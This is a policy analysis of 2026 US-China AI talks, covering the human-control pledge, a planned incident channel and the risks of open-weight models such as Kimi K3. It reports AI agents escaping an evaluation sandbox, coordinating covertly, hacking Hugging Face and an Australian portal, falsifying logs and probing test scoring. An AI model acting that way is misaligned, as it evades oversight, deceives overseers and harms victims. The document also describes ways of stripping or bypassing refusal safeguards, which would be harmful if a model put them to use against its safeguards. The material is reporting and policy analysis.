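The main reply is that repeating a promise in public can build a norm, even if the promise requires no sacrifice at first. One example is the statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Ronald Reagan used it in his 1984 State of the Union address, the United States and the Soviet Union adopted it jointly in 1985, and Trump, Xi and Putin repeated it in Shenzhen. If any of the three now spoke of winning a nuclear war, he would contradict his own declaration. The principle of human control may be starting to build a similar record. Xi affirmed it with a Democratic president in 2024 and, if Bessent is right, affirmed a version that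 extended beyond nuclear weapons with a Republican president in 2026.

The same example shows the limits of a norm. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian deployed strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Pentagon's 2025 assessment projected that China would have 1,000 nuclear warheads by the end of the decade. Putin acknowledged that nobody will have to comply with the Shenzhen declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, welcomed the line on nuclear war but said, "We need much more than rhetoric."

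There is less evidence that Lima got the two governments into the habit of agreeing. According to Sullivan, the Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 attributed the renewed discussions to alarm over Mythos, a new AI model. Lima may have made those discussions easier by showing that the governments could agree on something, but alarm over the model seems to have done more to start them.

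An unwritten promise is also a weak norm because other countries can't quote it. In 2018, Britain and Australia could cite China's commitments on commercial hacking because each had its own agreement with Beijing. The public version of the Shenzhen understanding rests on a television interview with Bessent, an American official, and Beijing could say he had misunderstood. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, and could fix this by publishing a single agreed sentence there.

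### Checking compliance, and the allies' position

Even a precisely worded agreement would be difficult to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a program made a decision inside a command post. Armed forces keep their command procedures secret because an inspector who learned how a country approves a launch might also learn how to block one. Software can also change after an inspection, so a system that waited for human approval while inspectors were present could act without it after the next update.

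Inspectors would need to know both that an officer was at the controls and that the officer had the time and information to refuse. The 2015 hacking accord was easier to monitor because break-ins left traces on the victims' networks. A breach of the Shenzhen understanding might be discovered only during a war, when the government responsible would have a strong reason to claim that a human had made the decision.

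Each government could publish its rules on who must approve which kinds of action, and how much time and information that person should have. Publishing the rules would not prove compliance, but it would let each side ask the other about specific requirements. Allies that take part in joint exercises could also learn something of how American commanders use AI in practice, although Beijing would have little reason to trust what those allies reported.

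The lack of verification matters least for nuclear weapons, because a leader who let software decide on a launch would be giving up his own power. Leaders have less incentive to keep humans in control of fast conventional fighting, where waiting for a human could mean losing a ship or a battle. If the promise were extended from nuclear weapons to military action in general, both sides would therefore have more reason to break it, and outsiders would still struggle to notice.

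Bessent described an understanding between two presidents and did not mention US allies. The Korea Times reports that the trip raised questions among allies about Trump's closeness to Xi and Putin, but it does not connect those questions to military AI. Countries that host American forces have a practical interest in the understanding, because an enemy might retaliate against bases on their territory. Allies whose troops share a command with American troops would also need to know whether the understanding covers allied systems that supply the warnings or targets on which an American commander acts.

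## The 2026 government dialogue and its incident channel

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI came during a wider attempt to restart government talks, which had lapsed after Geneva. In May 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. In September they held a first exchange and agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They also promised another exchange in November. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that that exchange took place or explained how the channel will work.

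### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry then announced that he and Xi had had a "constructive exchange" on AI and would establish a dialogue between their governments. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter about AI safety in China, noted at the time that the ministry had given no details of the agenda. Some news aggregators have since wrongly reported that the presidents signed an AI safety pact, when they had only agreed to talk.

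Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. The two sides met on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, when a Chinese delegation was in the United States for trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Officials had already discussed AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva in 2024. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in its headline, but its summary describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on economic and trade issues. The article gives little detail about what the two sides said about AI.

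The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The two governments had agreed on an incident channel by the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week. The White House published a fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and China's foreign ministry issued its own statement the next day. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, summarizes the American text, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese one.

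| | White House, 25 September | Chinese foreign ministry, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Direct line | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
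| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The texts differ mainly in what they call the subject. Trump claimed that Xi "seemed to like" his new term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is probably harmless as long as Washington uses the term to mean AI in general. If an official later took it literally, as a system far more capable than any person, the term "SI incident" would exclude almost every AI incident so far.

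Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each would give the other. Within days, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Beijing was more positive, calling the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

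### The missing November exchange

Bessent set out the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries would keep competing over AI but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. He expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release. He described the incident channel as still to be created, so it was presumably not working yet.

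Nine days later, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump told Fox News afterwards that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But in the remarks Frudd quotes, neither Trump nor Bessent describes a session on testing or announces that the channel has opened.

The presidents' conversation was probably not the promised exchange. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing for the exchange within the trade consultations. On 24 November, five days after Shenzhen, the Chinese news site Caixin still described the exchange as set for that month, in a photo caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). But the caption may only repeat the September announcement, and UDN gives no source for its date. No second report seems to confirm the date or describe a meeting that day. The two sides may have met quietly or let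 the deadline pass.

VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Washington announced plans for new tariffs on 25 November, including one of 20% on China, and that China's commerce ministry reserved the right to respond the next day. The same ministry had announced the first AI exchange. Holding the AI talks under the trade consultations gives them powerful sponsors and a place on the calendar, but it also exposes them to tariff disputes. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, a few weeks after Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami.

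### How much to attempt

American experts disagree about what the dialogue should try to achieve. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), proposes a regular exchange between technical specialists in the two governments. Each side would show the other how it tests for and addresses a short list of dangers, including AI help with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output that could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure. The two sides would not bargain, and neither would make its safeguards conditional on the other adopting the same ones.

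They take the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model, because each side already favoured the policy and officials had to negotiate only when and how to announce it. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two governments trusted each other a little more.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants to go further, with safety agreements that somewhat constrain China's AI development in return for modest constraints on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this treats the dialogue as arms control. McGuire himself seems to expect less than he wants. According to VOA, he told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship can support, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

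Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, has suggested an intermediate option, a crisis-management mechanism with agreed red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft and the use of models by non-state actors. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, worries that the United States will make strategic concessions.

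An exchange without bargaining largely avoids the concessions Heritage fears. MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly reject a deal in which China would get better chips in return for restricting its open-weight models, and they and McGuire agree that export controls should stay out of the talks. The exchange still carries a risk, because a good test for dangerous abilities also shows the other side which abilities to look for. American officials could share the design of a test and withhold the most sensitive questions and results.

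The greater weakness of the Brookings proposal is that sharing information helps only developers who lack it. A Chinese developer that doesn't know how to test a model for biological risks could learn from an American one, but information wouldn't by itself persuade a developer to wait if it already knows how to test and would rather release its model a month earlier. McGuire's constraints would address that case, but they would require some way of checking compliance, and neither government has offered one.

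Exchange alone can't produce an incident channel either, because the two governments have to agree on what to report and how quickly, and each would accept that duty partly because the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander leave some room for this by suggesting a possible commitment to make contact outside scheduled meetings when something urgent happens. Triolo's proposal fits the channel better but goes further than necessary, because a red line is a promise not to do something and the channel only needs a threshold for notifying the other side. Two governments that spy on each other might never agree on a red line against stealing models, but they could still agree to call when an AI agent escapes.

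Analysts have modest expectations. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Abiri would have the two governments next take up what developers must do before they release a system. That is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent described, so it may be the easiest place to start.

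### China's terms

Chinese officials have published few conditions. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". In late September, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to keep up exchanges through the dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China's state broadcaster has distinguished the security threats AI poses from competition over the technology.

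That distinction suits the dialogue, and Bessent drew a similar one when he described the Shenzhen understanding. But some cases involve both security and competition. If a Chinese company copied an American model's abilities by training on its answers, Washington might report it as a security incident while Beijing considered it ordinary competition. The two governments would do better to list the kinds of event they mean than to rely on the general distinction.

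Chinese scholars have been more specific. Their views are not government policy, but they influence the debate in Beijing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University asks for reciprocity and says China would not accept "being folded passively into" assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone. She would limit the talks to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and critical infrastructure. She also warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, and she wants developing countries to have a say in global rules.

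A mutual duty to report incidents could be awkward for the United States. If American companies run most of the strongest agents, they will probably have more of the serious accidents, and American officials will make most of the reports. China could collect a record of American failures while reporting few of its own. Critics in Congress might see this as unequal, even though both governments would have the same duties.

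Cai's last condition, that AI governance not become a closed club of a few powers, also conflicts with Kratsios's rejection of what he calls "a globalist scheme of control". An incident channel between the two governments fits both views only as long as nobody treats it as the start of something larger.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, made the clearest Chinese argument for an incident channel in May, four months before the governments agreed on one. She warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. She suggested that the two countries set up ways to communicate about incidents and work through hypothetical scenarios, jointly or in parallel.

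### How a warning would travel

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets out of its test environment and into the computers of a Chinese port. Neither government has published a procedure for such a case, but a working channel would need roughly these steps:

1. **Company report.** The company notices what has happened and tells the US government. Triolo thinks both countries would first need rules that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.
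2. **Domestic assessment.** Government technical staff find out whether the agent is still active and which foreign systems it has reached.
3. **Threshold.** Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report under the agreed definition.
4. **Message.** Washington tells Beijing what the agent is, when it escaped, how to recognize its traffic and what the company is doing to stop it.
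5. **Reply.** Beijing confirms that it has the message, says what it can see on its own networks and asks questions.
6. **Follow-up.** Both sides send updates until the agent has stopped, and Washington later explains the cause.

The threshold is the hardest of these to agree on. Triolo expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects a higher bar of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and would bring in the two leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems. Stephen Wu, an investor who spoke to AFP, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

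A low threshold would produce many messages about minor break-ins, and recipients might stop reading them carefully. With a high threshold, the call would come only after the damage was visible, when the victim might already suspect an attack. The governments could use both thresholds, sending a routine written notice about any agent that crosses the border and calling immediately when one reaches something dangerous.

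The content of the message matters as much as its speed. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the hotline in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. A government that had attacked deliberately would also claim that the incident was an accident.

Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Officials in Beijing find the agent in the port and think there is a 30% chance that Washington sent it on purpose. They believe an innocent Washington would report an accident 90% of the time, and a guilty one would make the same claim 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the attack was deliberate after such a message is

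(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 22%.

A bare assurance therefore lowers Beijing's suspicion by only eight percentage points. The message is more persuasive if it includes the company's records of the agent's actions, which Beijing can compare with the port's own logs. If a guilty government would hand over such records only 10% of the time, and an innocent one still 90% of the time, Beijing's estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack falls to about 5%.

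If no message comes, however, Beijing's suspicion rises from 30% to 63% with the original figures, since an innocent government would usually have sent one. An unused channel could therefore make a crisis worse than if the two governments had never promised to warn each other. This assumes that an innocent government knows about the accident in time to report it.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

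The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of that assumption. OpenAI's agents broke in during an evaluation of how well they could hack. METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They also falsified logs to hide their actions, according to the Reuters account that VOA cites. METR thought the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

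The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and contemporary reporting in Fortune. The last column of the table describes a hypothetical case in which the channel already existed.

| Date | What happened | What Washington could have told Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Probably nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | That someone had attacked the company |
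| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | That the attacker was probably a group of American AI agents, if OpenAI reported it at once |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | Little that Beijing couldn't read for itself |

No useful message could have gone out before 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after the public learned of the break-in. Most of that delay came before any government had a decision to make. Better monitoring inside OpenAI might have shortened the delay, but a faster line between Washington and Beijing would not have.

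Nine days would have been a long time if the agents' target had been Chinese. Chinese investigators might have traced hundreds of coordinated intruders to an American company and found that the intruders had covered their tracks. American officials would have truthfully denied any knowledge, but Beijing would have had little reason to believe them.

The victim was an American company, and whether Washington would have told Beijing depends on the threshold the governments had chosen. For comparison, an OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government health data portal.

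| Threshold | Hugging Face | Australian health portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access by an agent in either country (Triolo) | Yes | No, because Australia is neither country |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | Depends on the damage |
| A national security threat (US proposal of September) | Washington would decide | Washington would decide |

Washington would probably not have reported the attack to Beijing, because it had not obviously harmed China and a report would have embarrassed a leading American company and shown Beijing what its agents could do. But Beijing had an interest in knowing, because Chinese developers also publish models on Hugging Face and Chinese companies will run similar tests. A short notice that a large group of agents had escaped from an evaluation and worked together could have prompted those companies to check their own test environments.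 The notice need not have explained how the agents got in. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information, and technical details of this kind are an obvious example.

Public blame is another reason for either side not to report accidents. On 20 November Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, and called those models dangerous. The Hugging Face attack and the Aur0ra gang's use of Claude are counterexamples. A Chinese official who heard Bessent might expect Washington to use any accident Beijing reported as further evidence that Chinese models are dangerous. A rule against either government quoting the other's notices in public would help, although it would be hard to enforce.

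### Calls that went unanswered

The two countries already have direct lines for military emergencies, but these have often failed when one side most wanted to use them. They agreed on a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The fighter pilot died, and the American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's Asia coordinator, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

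In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers. China declined, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The equipment presumably worked, so the obstacle was China's decision not to talk.

China has also suspended regular meetings. Officers from the two countries have met since 1998 under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement to discuss safety at sea and in the air. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China cancelled those meetings along with other military talks. The two presidents agreed to restore military communication in November 2023, and the maritime talks resumed in spring 2024.

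Military talks between the United States and China are currently going well. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met from 18 to 20 November, reviewed how the two sides had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027. A working group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month. But these meetings took place in the same month as a friendly summit, so they are weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis.

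Analysts often explain the unanswered calls by saying that the two governments use communication differently. American officials tend to see a hotline as a way to keep an accident from escalating, while Chinese officials tend to see contact as dependent on good relations and may withhold it in protest. Chinese officers may also lack the authority to respond until senior leaders have settled on a position. If so, an AI channel that ran through political offices would be slowest in the incidents that leaders found most alarming.

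After two aircraft collide, each side knows who was involved and wants to blame the other. When an AI agent escapes, however, the victim needs technical information to stop it, and refusing a call would prolong its own losses. Beijing would therefore have more reason to answer a warning about an agent in a Chinese port than a complaint about a balloon. It would have less reason to answer if it was under suspicion itself.

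Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tension is high. The 2022 suspension gives reason to doubt this, and a confrontation over Taiwan is also when either military would be most likely to mistake a stray AI agent for the start of an attack. The governments could agree in advance to keep the channel open when they suspend other talks. They could also exchange test messages every day, so each would quickly notice if the other stopped answering. Neither step guarantees a reply in a crisis, but both would make a refusal more obvious.

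### Who would answer, and who else would hear

Neither government has said publicly who will run its end of the channel. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade team, chaired the September exchange, according to UDN. Their access to their presidents helps in reaching an agreement, but the channel also needs people who can examine logs at any hour. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure in Geneva partly on mismatched delegations and urge both governments to send senior officials and technical experts together. Triolo likewise expects that the channel would need its own technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

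Several existing bodies could supply them:

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Political lead | Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng and the commerce ministry |
| Testing AI models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Government-backed AI laboratories and institutes |
| Responding to network attacks | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | CNCERT, the national computer emergency team |
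| Regulating AI services | No single federal regulator | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Diplomatic messages | State Department | Foreign ministry |

The two network-response teams look like the best match because they already handle urgent reports about intrusions. They would need help from model testers to tell an escaped agent from a human hacker with good tools. China's Ministry of State Security and the American intelligence agencies will probably want to read the reports, but they should not run the channel. The United States has repeatedly accused the Chinese ministry of hacking, and Beijing is unlikely to trust an American spy agency with details of a weakness in a Chinese network.

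China may have an advantage at the first step, since a regulator with direct authority over AI companies can demand a report. It may be slower later if technical staff have to wait for political approval before they send anything abroad. American officials could be free to call their Chinese counterparts but unaware of the incident because the company hasn't told them.

US allies have no role in the arrangement as the two governments have described it. In the Australian case, the agent belonged to an American company and the victim was an allied government, so a warning sent only to Beijing would not have reached the country that needed it. Washington could warn Canberra through their close intelligence and cyber ties, but it has not publicly promised to do so. An ally whose systems were at risk from a Chinese agent would depend on Beijing to tell Washington and on Washington to pass the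 message along.

That second step could fail even with good will on both sides. Governments often share sensitive information on condition that the recipient not pass it on, and China might attach that condition to everything it sends. Beijing may be especially reluctant to let its warnings reach the governments that joined Washington in blaming Chinese hackers for the 2021 Microsoft Exchange break-ins. It might accept a narrower rule that lets either side forward a warning only to countries whose own systems the agent has reached. The same rule would let China warn its partners about American agents.

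## Keeping powerful models from non-state actors when weights are published

The incident channel would help only after something had gone wrong, while the protocol that Scott Bessent promised in May 2026 was aimed at prevention. He told CNBC that it would set out best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He raised the subject again at a G20 finance meeting in late August, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. But the two governments' September statements mention only the dialogue and the channel, and neither government seems to have published a protocol since.

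Bessent's wording suits a model that a company keeps on its own computers. Officials were worried at the time about criminals or terrorists exploiting Anthropic's Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Anthropic had declined to release Mythos publicly. China's models are almost all open-weight, so a terrorist can get them as easily as anyone else. In the same interview, Bessent said Washington would put "US best practices, US values" into the rules and then take them to the world. By October he was talking about the Chinese models, and he thought officials in Beijing "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*.

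### What it takes to deny access

A company that keeps its weights private can control access in four ways. It can protect the weights from theft, since a thief could run the model without the company's knowledge. It can check who its customers are and reserve the most dangerous abilities for organizations it has vetted. It can monitor use, with classifiers that scan requests and staff who close suspicious accounts. And it can train the model to refuse harmful requests. None of these is reliable alone. For example, the Aur0ra hackers got past refusals by starting a new session, but every attempt on a company's own service leaves a record that the company can use to close the account.

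Publishing the weights undoes most of this.

| Control | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Securing the weights | Pointless, since anyone can download them |
| Checking customers | Possible only on the developer's own service, or where another host chooses to do it |
| Monitoring use | Impossible on a user's private servers |
| Refusing requests | The training stays in the files, but users can remove it |

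*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. One method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppresses it. Another is to train the model a little further on examples of compliance. Often neither method is necessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but complied when the testers asked again a few times.

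A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't withdraw them if it discovers a mistake. When the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, the company could withdraw the model from everyone. If a developer found a dangerous ability in published weights, it could remove that ability from the next version, but existing copies would keep working.

### Kimi K3

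Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the model could hack. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In one test, ExploitBench, a model has to turn each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

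The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

With only one success in ten attempts, K3's real success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model its initial access. But a low success rate can be enough for criminals with many targets. At one success in ten, a gang that attacked 50 equally weak networks would expect to take over five. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a security company's test of its own copy of K3, found the model particularly good at turning partial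 access into a complete attack.

K3's safeguards blocked none of the hacking that UK AISI and CAISI asked it to attempt. The American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off so that the testers could measure their full ability. The scores therefore understate K3's appeal to a criminal, who would face filters on the American models but very few on K3.

Few criminals could run Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model at home. Its technical page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored as four-bit numbers, which take up about 1.4 terabytes. That is more than the combined memory of the eight Nvidia H200 chips in a common type of AI server. A gang would probably have to rent servers or use a copy hosted by someone else, and either would leave a trail of payments. But companies that rent out chips don't normally see which models their customers run, and smaller models need much less hardware.

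### How far behind the open models are

K3 is part of a rapid improvement in Chinese models. In 2025, the best American model that CAISI tested solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. By July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, an American model only four months older. GLM-5.2's overall abilities were closer to those of a model from December 2025. Independent tests like these matter because developers choose which scores to publish. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 did worse on some tests that the company's own report did not include.

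GLM-5.2 also had mixed safeguards. It refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that weren't worded as openly criminal. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test measured how readily the model answered but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show how useful they would be. In another test, no publicly known attack hijacked an agent running on GLM-5.2.

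AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of February 2026, and got about as far through the simulated company network as a closed model from November 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it used fewer such tests.

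Defenders have roughly four to seven months to fix their systems before anyone can get the same abilities without safeguards. In April 2026, AISI saw one of the largest jumps in hacking ability so far, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. At that lag, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November. K3 was still well short of that level in July, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump.

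Price also matters to anyone who plans many attacks. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

### The distillation dispute

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released K3, Michael Kratsios accused the company of developing the model by distilling Fable, Anthropic's most advanced public model. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. The technique is common and often legitimate, but American officials regard covert, large-scale distillation as theft. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Bessent had said the day before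 that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, and he threatened sanctions.

Kratsios said the government had information about the distillation, but news reports of his statement contain no evidence that outsiders could check. Anthropic accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, according to Hamit's *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that in September Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns by several Chinese developers. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it isn't a neutral source.

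Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. Beijing replied to the threat of sanctions rather than to the details. Its commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

The dates give some reason to doubt the White House's account. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, only 37 days before K3 appeared, and Fable was off the market for part of that time. But Kyle Chan says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation matters most in post-training, when a developer refines a model that already has its basic abilities. Moonshot could have built most of K3 by its own methods and still used Fable's answers near the end. In that case, Moonshot's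 statement about architecture and the American charge could both be partly true.

Later reporting suggests that Chinese developers did depend on American models to some extent. An unnamed source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, and the same report says the safeguards have slowed Moonshot too. They would have little effect on a company that didn't use the outputs of American models. This evidence is anonymous, though, and doesn't show what went into K3.

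Distillation is relevant to criminals because it can copy a model's skills without its safeguards, but it can copy only what the original model will answer. Fable blocks sensitive questions about hacking and biology, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at exploits. If so, Fable's refusals limited what K3 could learn as well as what customers could ask. But K3 may also have scored poorly because Moonshot put less effort into hacking skills.

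### Washington's decision so far

The Trump administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models but met resistance from American technology companies. By September it had taken no steps against them and had exempted them from its voluntary framework for frontier models. The Center for American Progress points out that Chinese models therefore faced fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones did.

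Zhou (2026) reports in a newsletter article, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, that by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list. Zhou describes a narrower response made up of technical defences by American developers, bans on government purchases and support for American open-weight models. A rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese developers' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The rule may delay their next models, but it does not affect copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

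A US ban on using Chinese models would stop law-abiding businesses from using them, but criminals could still download the files from a server abroad. Sanctions over distillation would also not address the main danger, because a model that a company built without distillation could be just as useful to a terrorist.

### For and against publishing weights

The case against publishing is strongest for models that could help cause mass harm. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that open distribution makes many standard protections ineffective, and finds gaps in the European Union's AI rules for this reason. A company that misjudges a closed model can tighten its filters the same day, but misjudging a model with published weights exposes everyone to the consequences, including people in countries that had no say in the release. Once a capable model without safeguards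 is public, stricter refusals in other models add little protection, because attackers can use the unprotected one. Biology is more worrying than hacking because developers can often repair a software flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes months at best.

Some Chinese developers have also done little to make their models refuse harmful requests. According to a Just Security article critical of Chinese models, one DeepSeek model complied with all of CAISI's test requests for help with hacking and internet fraud, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

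Supporters of open release can point to the July break-in at Hugging Face, where, according to Xiao, an open model from Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agents. Defenders can run such a model on their own machines without sending stolen data, or details of their own weaknesses, to an outside company, and nobody can withdraw it during an emergency. Researchers need access to weights for some safety work, including some of AISI's. Open models are also cheap to adapt, which helps hospitals and ministries in poorer countries. If the whole world relied on a few American companies, it would be exposed to their prices, their failures and their government's orders. Fable's sudden withdrawal in June showed customers the risk of such dependence.

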